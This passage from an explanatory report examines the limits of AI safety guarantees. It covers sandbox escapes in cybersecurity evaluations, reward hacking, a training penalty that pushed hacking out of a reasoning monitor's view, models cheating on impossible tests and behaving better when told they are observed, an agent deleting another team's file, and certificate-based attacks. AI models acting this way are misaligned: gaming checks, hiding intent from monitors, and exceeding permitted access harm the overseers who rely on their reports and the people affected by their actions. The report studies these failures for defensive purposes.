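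### What the developers changed

Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of rules, and says it follows them too:

- By default, the sandbox connects only to the service that runs the model, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
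- Before the evaluation, the model itself tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The evaluators confirm that each task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets, actions and networks are permitted, and it phrases limits as instructions instead of claims.
- A live monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and ends the run if the model goes outside the permitted area.

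The rule about instructions directly addresses the false description. An experiment with Mythos 5 suggests how much it can achieve. Anthropic restarted the model near its harmful actions and inserted a message limiting it to the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next turn, but only 40% of the time when three turns came in between. A limit given at the start might work better than one inserted in the middle of an attack, but the incidents involved runs of more than a thousand actions, over which an early instruction could lose its effect.

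Checking the sandbox before each evaluation would probably have prevented the four incidents, since the connection was open. Such a check is a weaker defence against unknown flaws. Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software during recent internal tests. It did find that models had exploited several configuration mistakes, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere.

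OpenAI removed the package service from the affected environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. Two separate layers of network control surround each machine, so that code can't get out if one layer fails. Staff are also now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, staff confirmed much of what was happening and still let the test continue, so the new rule will help only if they also recognise that what they have confirmed is serious.

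OpenAI's new rules ban direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web content to tasks that need it. Other research can use the same service to fetch live pages, case by case. The exception matters because in May agents used an earlier web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face, then set up a relay there to the wider internet. OpenAI has added controls that look for unusual traffic volumes and for data leaving the network, and it plans to have its own models attack the environment regularly. It accepts that a single check is not enough, since several changes that look harmless can combine to open a gap.

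AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and has improved its sandboxes and monitoring. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In a sealed sandbox, the computers and the network have to meet that requirement. If a test needs the live internet, something must also distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones on the same site, which even a proof like Moon and Varshney's can't do.

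## When optimisation moves behaviour into the uncovered region

After OpenAI closed the escape routes it knew about, its agents found another in less than two days. Behaviour can get into the part that a guarantee leaves uncovered in three ways:

- An attacker searches for the gap, as in certificate spoofing. The system itself doesn't change.
- Training rewards something that happens to fall in the gap. Nobody has to look for it, and the behaviour becomes part of the model, so every copy has it.
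- An agent finds the gap while working on a task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the web found a way to write to a German wiki.

The right response depends on whether the gap is found by an outside attacker, during training, or by an agent at work. Limiting the number of attempts slows an outside attacker, but it doesn't suit training, where the developer makes the attempts and wants many of them. The developer has to correct the reward instead, and may have to go back to an earlier version of the model. If an agent finds the gap at work, closing it may be enough, unless the agent has already told others.

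An agent can also find a gap during training, and the reward then makes exploiting it more common. Suppose one attempt in a thousand exploits a fault in the scoring, and each round of training multiplies the odds of doing so by 1.5. After 17 rounds, about half of all attempts exploit the fault. If each round multiplies the odds by only 1.01, the share after 17 rounds is still about 1.2 in a thousand.

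### Telling movement from use

Failures in a gap don't show that any behaviour moved there. Suppose a company finds 100 leaks of confidential data a month, 80 by email and 20 through file uploads, then blocks every email leak. The table shows four possible results.

| What happens to the email leaks | Leaks through uploads | Total leaks | Share through uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All move to uploads | 100 | 100 | 100% |
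| 30 move to uploads | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| None move | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| None move, and most upload leaks stop too | 5 | 5 | 100% |

In every row, all the remaining leaks are in the uncovered part, but the block prevented no leaks in the first row and almost all of them in the last. The uncovered part's share of leaks therefore can't show whether leaks moved there. The company needs the number of leaks through uploads before and after the block. It also needs a comparison, such as a similar office without the block, because leaks through uploads might have increased anyway.

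### Why optimising a measure drains what it omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions a measure that leaves something out will drive it down. They describe a person who asks a robot to improve the world. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the theorem makes these assumptions:

- The person's true value U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
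- Resources are limited. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.
- The robot's goal, the proxy, depends on only some of the attributes. It is continuous and rises with each of those.
- The robot improves the proxy step by step and eventually gets it as high as it can go.

If the state settles at some point s*, then

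s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy omits.

The proof is that if an omitted attribute had settled above its lowest value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. That would increase the proxy, so the original state could not have maximised it.

For example, let the true value be √a + √b + √c, with a + b + c = 12 and no attribute below 0. The best split is (4, 4, 4), which has a true value of 6. If the robot's goal includes only √a + √b, it will move to (6, 6, 0). The measured part rises from 4 to 4.90, but the true value falls from 6 to 4.90 because c has fallen to 0.

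The loss depends on the starting point and on how far the omitted attribute can fall. From (0, 0, 12), where the true value is 3.46, moving to (6, 6, 0) is an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accordingly say that the end state "may not even be suboptimal". If something else keeps c from falling below 3, the robot stops at (4.5, 4.5, 3), where the true value is 5.97, so a modest minimum for the omitted attribute prevents nearly all of the loss.

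Their second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited losses. For any level of true value u, the possible states worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set, so no attribute can go to infinity in either direction while the total value stays acceptable. Optimising any incomplete proxy of this kind then pushes the true value arbitrarily low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if optimisation always has this effect, the condition must be true.

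Showing this takes a different example from the square-root one, whose true value never falls below 0. Let the true value be a + b + c and the limit on resources be eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ ≤ 3. The true value is highest at (0, 0, 0), where it is 0. A robot that maximises the proxy a + b will push c as low as it can. If the lowest possible c changes from −5 to −10, a + b rises by less than 0.005 and the true value falls by about 5. Each further cut to c frees fewer resources, but the robot still makes it because the proxy leaves out c.

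Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they measure only the first two. The true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers measure.

An earlier version of the idea comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied employees who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can be better than payment by results. For example, paying teachers for their pupils' test scores may reduce the time they spend on what the tests leave out. *Incomplete Contracting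 and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards for AI with contracts between people. Both are usually incomplete, partly because some of what matters is too hard to enforce in a contract or build into a reward.

The theorem becomes relevant only when someone trains or selects a system to do well on what a partial guarantee covers, because the guarantee isn't a goal in itself. This happens with certificates. Tramèr and colleagues found that training digit classifiers to resist larger changes made them worse at detecting when a 1 had become a 7. The training rewarded stability but omitted sensitivity to real differences.

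Two remedies in the paper don't require a complete measure. In the first, the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. If c has to stay at 4 in the square-root example, any gain in the measured part is also a gain in true value. But the designers need a way to tell whether the robot has changed something they didn't list. In the second, people revise the proxy regularly, so that the robot never has time to drain one attribute completely. This only works if they notice which attribute is falling.

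### A penalty on what a model writes

Google accidentally ran a test of this kind. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

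| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, while the solutions themselves were getting worse.

If the number of unmentioned shortcuts had stayed the same, as in the third row of the email example, their share could have risen from 11.2% to 36.4% only if the total number of shortcuts had fallen by about 69%. But the features associated with hacking became more common. If shortcuts increased in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

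On that estimate, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, much less than the 61% drop in words about hacking. The model probably used fewer of these words even when it mentioned a shortcut. A monitor that counted them would therefore have greatly overstated the improvement.

For comparison, Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty moved behaviour out of the monitor's view, since ordinary training didn't have the same effect. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because the comparison measured what the model wrote, not how often it cheated. Both results also come from small-scale training, and a larger model might respond differently.

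A simple calculation shows why a penalty can have this effect. Let r be the extra reward that a shortcut brings compared with honest work, p the penalty if the model mentions it, and c the cost of leaving it out of the reasoning, for instance because the model solves problems less well when it can't write down its plan. The three options then have these values:

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 0 |
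| Shortcut, mentioned | r − p |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | r − c |

Suppose a shortcut adds r = 5 to the reward, hiding it subtracts c = 1, and the penalty applies only to shortcuts the model mentions. With a penalty of 0.5, training favours mentioned shortcuts. With a penalty of 2, it favours unmentioned ones, and raising the penalty to 100 changes nothing because the model already avoids it. If c were 6, a penalty above 5 would make honest work the best option. The penalty therefore works only if hiding a shortcut subtracts more reward than the shortcut adds.

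Google cites the accident in explaining why it doesn't normally penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anthropic also tries to avoid penalising reasoning, but found in 2026 that several configuration mistakes had caused it to do so in a fraction of its training runs. It has since added technical safeguards.

### When the training tasks have gaps

Even a reward for honesty can have a gap. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, kept gaming such a reward by adding disclaimers and caveats. The reward evidently favoured caveats whether or not they were useful to the reader. The model had also begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up from tasks that did.

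Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier, which had not yet learned these habits, and changed the tasks before continuing training. The habits therefore developed during training, but the case doesn't show how much each task contributed.

Training tasks with gaps were common. By the spring, Anthropic was producing new training environments (tasks together with their scoring) faster than its systems could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and reviewed the existing environments. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as exploitable scoring, broken tasks and configuration mistakes, and put them back only after repairs. Some gaps had survived earlier checks because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

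To find out how such environments can affect a model, Anthropic deliberately trained one on 80 real environments. Each had either been exploited by a model in at least one training run or been found exploitable in a quality review. The researchers then put the trained model into simulated situations, some based on the incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Another language model produced the results of the first model's actions.

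The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and keep trying to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The same model before this training did not behave as badly in the cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

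Because of the comparison with the earlier version, this is strong evidence that training changed the behaviour. It also suggests that the effect spreads, since the model could learn a general willingness to cause harm for a high score without a sandbox escape in any of the 80 environments. But Anthropic chose only environments with known faults, so the experiment shows what can happen when every environment is faulty, not what would happen with a normal mixture of tasks. Anthropic suspects that faulty environments contributed to its own incidents, but says they were not the only cause.

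### Tasks that reward finding a gap

A faulty task can lead a model into behaviour that a safety guarantee doesn't cover, even without further training. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, perhaps by changing the test or writing code that recognises it, so every pass counts as cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger ones generally cheated more.

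In the earlier calculation, an impossible task gives r its maximum value because honest work earns no reward. The results show that models exploit the gap, but not that they do so because honest work can't succeed. Showing that would require the same models' cheating rates on solvable versions of the tasks. OpenAI's agents offer a partial comparison, since nearly all the tasks they discussed on their message board were ones no model had ever solved.

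Restricting access to the tests closes only some of these gaps. A model that can read a test but not edit it can't change the test's 5 to 4, but it can still write a function that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2. If it can't see the tests at all, it has to guess what they contain.

A way to exploit a gap can also spread from one agent to another. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the method spread within 27 minutes. The agents had instructions not to cheat, but 14% did.

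The spread shows that some agents changed their behaviour once the method was available. Most did not, and more agents reported the cheating (about a quarter) than took part in it. But a cheating minority can still determine the outcome if a developer keeps only the highest-scoring answers.

By the end of 2026, the strongest models no longer seemed to be the ones that cheated most. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a test by the security company Gray Swan, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. The test counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer, crosses a forbidden boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, supposed to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

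According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Every model faced the same tasks, so the tasks don't explain these differences. The rates measure how often each model exploited the gaps in this test, but not whether the models that cheated less here also cheat less elsewhere.

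That is a real doubt for Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the model and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, in an environment that offered a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but hardly changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%.

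Only one line differed, so the experiment shows that Fable 5.2's behaviour depends on whether it is told about the test. There are at least two explanations. The model may behave better when it expects someone to check, in which case a test it recognises will understate how much it cheats in ordinary use. Or the line may make clear that the task is to behave well rather than to score highly. The work took only a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

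The low rates also depend on what a grader detects. On a broader set of tests, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan reported the same rate for both. Some of Fable 5.2's solutions looked honest at first, and the grader seemed to have made a mistake. Closer reading showed that the model had reported numbers that differed from those in its code. A grader that read only the report would have missed this.

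### When behaviour does not move

Criminologists study a similar effect, which they call displacement. If a shop installs cameras, thieves may go to another shop, come at another time or turn to another kind of crime. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond what the measure was meant to cover, in 27%. When crime did move to another place, less tended to move than was prevented.

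These figures show that blocking one route doesn't always send all the harm to another, but they are a poor estimate of how often AI behaviour will move. A thief has limited time and may not know where the cameras end, whereas a model in training can attempt a task many times, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Agents on a message board can also tell each other about a gap within minutes. The evaluations may also have missed some displacement, because a thief who moves to a distant town or a very different crime is hard to trace.

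Behaviour probably moves only a little when optimisation pressure is weak. In the square-root example, going halfway from (4, 4, 4) to (6, 6, 0) gives (5, 5, 2), which raises the measured part by 0.47 and lowers the true value by only 0.11. The second half of the move raises the measured part by another 0.43 but lowers the true value by 0.99. A developer who stops halfway gets more than half of the measured gain with about a tenth of the loss. Finding the right place to stop is harder, because the measured part rises almost as fast in the second half as in the first.

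The uncovered option may also be too difficult. GhostCert, for example, failed to spoof an ensemble with strong noise when it could make only small changes. An attacker under that limit might give up or try a different kind of attack. However, this deterrent lasts only while the attack stays difficult, and an improved method can make it easier without any change to the defence.

Finally, covering some attributes can also protect others that the measure leaves out. The theorem assumes that attributes compete for resources, but sometimes increasing one also increases another. Suppose that in the square-root example c must be at least half of a. Maximising √a + √b then leads to (3.2, 7.2, 1.6), with a true value of 5.74 instead of 4.90, even though the robot still ignores c.

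For AI models, such a link could come from training. A model that loses reward for cheating on some tasks might learn not to cheat at all. Anthropic found that training environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking, which suggests that this is possible. But the model might instead learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating that the trainer detects, as happened in Google's run.

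Anthropic tried to allow for both when it extended its live monitoring for sandbox escapes to training. It modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

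## How a guarantee should state its limits

Anthropic could adjust its monitor because it had built the monitor and knew how it might fail. Most people who rely on a safety guarantee didn't build the system and know only what the developer tells them. If the developer leaves out a limit, users have no reason to add a defence to cover it.

### What a full statement contains

A full statement has eight parts. The table gives an example of what can go wrong without each one.

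| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact object, including version, build and arithmetic | A sabotaged digit classifier gets 98.11% or 0.11% of pictures right, depending on how many it processes at a time |
| The property | Users take "the same label" to mean "the right label" |
| The covered region, with units | A radius of 1.16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is a radius of 296 on a scale from 0 to 255 |
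| The confidence | Users treat a procedure that may err once in 200 runs as certain |
| The assumptions, and who establishes each | A proof assumes that no message arrives twice, but the network can duplicate messages |
| The channels it covers and those it doesn't | A monitor approves an agent's final text and misses the login file that the agent changed |
| Known exclusions | A user expects a certificate for small pixel changes to cover a rotated picture |
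| What would void it | A software update changes the order of additions, and the proof no longer applies to the running program |

Assume-guarantee reasoning is weakest where nobody is responsible for an assumption, and the risk is greatest when two organisations work together. In the Claude incidents, the prompts described a limit on internet access that nobody had enforced. A written statement of which company blocks the connection, and which one checks that it is blocked before each test, might have exposed the misunderstanding.

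A list of exclusions can't be complete, because it contains only what somebody has thought of. For years, nobody noticed that the security proofs for Wi-Fi left out key installation. A guarantee's statement therefore has to define what the guarantee covers and treat everything else as uncovered, whether or not it is listed.

### Rewriting "this classifier is certified robust"

This sentence is about a classifier, but a smoothing certificate is about one picture. Suppose the voting program of Cohen and colleagues labels a photograph "goldfinch" with the same figures as in the earlier example, σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.990 on the label's true share, so the certified radius is again 1.16. A full statement could look like this:

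| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Object | The voting classifier built from version 3.2 of the network, with σ = 0.5, on the named software and processor. The network on its own has no certificate |
| Property | The classifier will not return any label other than "goldfinch", but it may abstain |
| Covered region | Every picture within an ℓ2 distance of 1.16 from this one, measured after resizing to 224 by 224 pixels, with colour values from 0 to 1 |
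| Confidence | The procedure overestimates the label's share at most once in 1,000 runs. Each later vote has its own error limit, also one in 1,000 |
| Assumptions | The operator draws fresh noise for each query and keeps it secret. The developer has checked that rounding does not change the votes |
| Channels | The certificate covers the colour values that reach the classifier. It does not cover the camera, the resizing program or the software that acts on the label |
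| Known exclusions | The label may be wrong. Someone may have altered the picture before certification. Most shifts, rotations and changes in brightness fall outside the region |
| Void if | The developer changes the network, the noise strength or the resizing, or an attacker can predict the noise |

A guarantee has to include its confidence level because researchers choose different error rates. *Et Tu Certifications* allows one error in 200 runs, while Cohen and colleagues allow one in 1,000. For 10,000 pictures, the first rate allows up to 50 overestimates on average and the second up to 10.

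The radius also needs context. Cullen and colleagues point out that users learn little from a radius of 2 alone, because all the pictures in a collection might lie within that distance of each other, or none might. Examples on either side of the limit would help, such as the single changed colour value that stays within the radius and the invisible brightening that exceeds it.

A claim about the whole classifier has to be a statistic. For example, the best networks that Cohen and colleagues built label 37% of ImageNet test pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 1.0. That figure is less impressive than "certified robust", but a buyer can use it to compare products.

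### A published list of assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, a small program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the proofs to apply to a real computer. The main assumptions are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, or a similar amount for other types, are correct.
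- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- For the proof of confidentiality, the model includes every channel that can carry information.

The Foundation acknowledges that the last assumption is false. The confidentiality proof covers the storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, so protecting secrets from a program that can measure time requires another defence. According to the list, this assumption does not affect the proof that the code meets its specification.

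The assumption about devices means that the builder of a system must also have the driver verified for any device that can write directly to memory, because that driver could overwrite the kernel. For the part of the proof about how the kernel uses memory, the developers had to work out the necessary conditions themselves. The Foundation warns that the machine check can't show whether they found all of them.

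The list does not tell readers whether their copy of seL4 is verified. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that a downloaded copy may not be, because the proofs do not cover every configuration. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* adds that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't capture. Readers therefore need several documents to get a full statement of what the guarantee covers.

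The Foundation argues that the assumptions are not a weakness, because they reduce what people have to check from many thousands of lines of code to a few small pieces. This is a good argument if the list of assumptions is complete. The Foundation considers an error in the proof checker very unlikely, and advises anyone who is worried to look first at the assumptions about code and hardware.

Moon and Varshney give a similar account of their proof about an AI agent's permitted actions. They name three ways in which a harmful action could still occur:

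- The proof fails. The verifier would detect this.
- The agent affects the outside world by a route that bypasses the checked interface.
- The policy omits something that its writers wanted to forbid.

The verifier can't detect the second or third. Moon and Varshney also exclude operating-system flaws, hardware faults, timing and concurrency effects. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, as an example of what can go wrong beneath a verified layer.

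Stating all this lets readers work out which other defences the agent needs. Moon and Varshney call their guarantee "universal", and someone who remembers only that word could easily take it to cover every kind of harm.

### How the limit on a Windows certificate got lost

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A protection profile sets out the requirements and the conditions of use, and an assurance level from 1 to 7 indicates how much confidence the evaluation supports. In October 2002, Windows 2000 reached level 4, and the evaluators also found that it met the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999).

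That profile is meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". It covers accidental or casual attempts to breach security, but not determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers. It also assumes that every system the computer communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security rules. An office computer connected to the open internet does not meet that condition.

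The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which ran the US evaluation programme, published its official evaluation report, the *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report*, in 2002. The report describes the expected surroundings as "a relatively benign environment" but warns that users may try to get around the security controls. In the profile, however, authorised users are expected to cooperate. The two documents therefore don't show that the evaluators trusted every user, but they leave some doubt about which insider attacks they covered.

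Microsoft announced the certificate in a press release four days after the date of the report (Microsoft, 2002) and published an interview with two of its executives the same day (Microsoft, 2002). News coverage included Galli's (2002) article *Windows 2000 Passes Security Test*. How much a reader could learn depended on which of these they read.

| Document | What a reader could learn | What a reader could not learn |
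|---|---|---|
| NIAP's report | The profile, the exact versions and the assumptions | How the product would stand up to determined attackers |
| Microsoft's press release | The assurance level and the features tested | The profile and its assumption about users |
| Microsoft's interview | That certified products may still have vulnerabilities | That Windows had met the same profile that the interview named for a rival product |
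| Galli's article | That the evaluation included Service Pack 3, a large update | The profile, and the additional fix in the evaluated version |

In the interview, a Microsoft executive said that the rival system, Solaris, had a certificate for the Controlled Access Protection Profile but had not gone through as many real-world scenarios as Windows. A reader could easily think the profile limited only Solaris. The executives also called the Windows certificate the highest level. The scale went up to 7, but commercial laboratories under the US scheme evaluated products only up to level 4.

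Galli reports that Microsoft's Craig Mundie said anyone using Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 was running exactly the evaluated system. But according to NIAP, the evaluated versions also included a fix, Q326886. Even customers who installed that fix would leave the evaluated configuration when they installed the next security update. They could keep the certificate only by leaving a known flaw unfixed. A guarantee should state which updates customers can install without voiding it.

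Shapiro argued in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that an assurance level means nothing without the protection profile. His example is a customer who needs a program that paints the screen black and buys one certified to paint it red reliably. He also warned that the profile used for Windows was too weak for computers that use email or the internet, although no standard profile for operating systems was more complete at the time.

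Shapiro went further and wrote that a level 4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. That is misleading about this evaluation, because the evaluators ran Microsoft's automated tests on five configurations and wrote some tests of their own. But the main point still holds, since thorough testing against a weak set of requirements doesn't make the requirements stronger.

The limit got lost because the short version of the result left it out. Anyone could look up the profile and the evaluation report, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) explained that a certificate doesn't show that a product will meet its readers' needs. Shapiro suggested writing the result as "CAPP/EAL4", which puts the profile's initials in front of the level. "Certified to ℓ2 radius 1.16" would likewise include the limit in a classifier's result.

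### Limits that a user can check

Developers of automated vehicles call the covered region the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. A company might limit a system to motorways in daylight, at up to 100 km/h, with no more than light rain.

A passenger can understand most of these conditions, and the car can check some of them with its map, clock and rain sensor. If the conditions no longer hold, the car needs a safe response, such as handing control to the driver or stopping. This is one way to apply Seshia and colleagues' suggestion that a car check its assumptions as it drives.

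Engineers need a more precise version, with "light rain" defined in millimetres an hour, so that they can test it. From the domain alone, a passenger can learn when not to use the system, but not how often it fails in permitted conditions. A mattress on a dry motorway at noon is within the example's limits, even if the car can't avoid it.

Language models are harder to describe in this way because there is no agreed measure of how far a new request is from the ones a developer has tested. For them, it may be easier to state which events would make a safety judgement unreliable.

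### What the EU asks of AI developers

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long used safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. A good safety case lists each assumption separately so that reviewers can challenge each one. For example, a safety case for a cybersecurity test might include the claim that the model can't harm outsiders because the sandbox has no internet connection. A reviewer can then ask who checked that the sandbox was offline and when.

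The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks for something similar from developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must write a Model Report for each model, justifying in detail why the model's systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm) are acceptable. The report must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold".

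Several other parts of the Code correspond to parts of a full statement:

- Signatories describe the model's versions and how they differ in risk.
- They explain their assumptions about how people will use the model.
- They name the kinds of attacker that their security measures should stop.
- They describe the limitations of their safety measures. The Code's example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour harder to detect later.
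- They add a safety margin, which takes into account that tests may underestimate the model and that people may get around the safety measures.

A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification. Such grounds include one of the listed conditions coming true, a significant change in the model's abilities or tools, and a serious incident or near miss involving the same model or a similar one. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the signatory must finish the update before releasing the change. Signatories must also provide an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

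If a developer's justification depends on a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, its stated limits should include the case where the reasoning stops revealing what the model does. To notice this, the developer has to compare the reasoning with the model's solutions, because counting suspicious words can mislead, as it would have in Google's accidental training run.

The rule covers only conditions that are reasonably foreseeable, and it doesn't require developers to make them measurable, although the Code does require this for levels of risk. A condition like "if the model becomes much more capable" would be hard to check, unlike "if the model completes more than 20% of this set of tasks". Another weakness is that the developer is usually the first to judge whether the justification has failed, and may have good commercial reasons to decide that it hasn't.

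Regulators now have more power to challenge that judgement. The obligations for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that lawmakers have postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, but not these powers. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. The AI Act's obligations also apply to providers that haven't.

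### Does publishing a limit help attackers?

The main objection to stating limits clearly is that it shows attackers where to attack. *Et Tu Certifications* provides evidence for this with an attack that uses certificates to find very small changes to a picture that produce a wrong label. Before the attack succeeds, a certificate marks an area where no wrong label exists, so the attacker needn't search there. Once the attack has found a wrong label, the certificate around the altered picture shows how far the attacker can move back towards the original without losing that label.

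The paper reports that this attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks. The next table compares it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that doesn't use certificates. The median change is measured in ℓ2 distance and covers only successful attacks.

| Pictures | Noise σ | Success with certificates | Success of PGD | Median change with certificates | Median change of PGD |
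|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 |

The CIFAR-10 results are the clearest evidence of the new attack's advantage, because the two attacks succeeded about equally often and its changes were 10% to 14% smaller. On ImageNet its changes were much smaller, but it also failed much more often. If it succeeded mainly on the easier pictures, the medians overstate its advantage. It was also faster, taking about 4.5 seconds per ImageNet picture with σ = 0.5, compared with 51 seconds for PGD.

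The researchers conclude that developers should keep certificates confidential. Hiding only the radius would not be enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise strength can calculate it. In the goldfinch example, an attacker could use the vote share of 0.990 and the noise strength of 0.5 to calculate the radius of 1.16. The researchers therefore recommend releasing only the label. They did not test how well this works, and they acknowledge that a determined attacker could build a substitute model and attack that instead.

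Keeping the certificates secret can't help against an attacker who has a copy of the classifier, because the attacker can run the vote and calculate them. The experiments assumed an attacker with detailed access to the model. Secrecy is more useful for a service that keeps its model private and can limit the number of queries.

The sandbox with 10 open routes out of 10,000 shows when secrecy is valuable. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting the defender, who then stops the attack. An attacker who has to guess gets data out with a probability of about

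0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.091, or 9%.

An attacker with a list of the open routes doesn't risk being detected through failed attempts on the closed ones. If nobody watches for failed attempts or responds to alerts, keeping the list secret only delays attackers.

The case for disclosure is strongest for general limits. When the seL4 Foundation states that its confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, attackers learn little, because Lampson described timing channels in 1973. But a customer relying on the proof may learn that their system needs another defence. Similarly, most attackers who study image classifiers already know that a pixel certificate doesn't cover rotation, but many buyers probably don't.

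Cullen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the attack, make a similar distinction. They want only people with trusted access to a model to see its certificates, but they want clear public explanations of what certificates cover. They also recommend open code that outsiders can audit, and cite OpenDP, a shared library of privacy tools whose developers carefully check its code and proofs.

The researchers who developed the attack published it with its code. They argued that security which depends on ignoring new kinds of attack is illusory, and that publishing other attacks had led to defences against them. This argument is stronger for a flaw in a method, which many people can help repair, than for an open route in one company's network, which only that company can close.

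### Different details for different readers

Developers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can give different readers different amounts of detail.

| Reader | What to disclose | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
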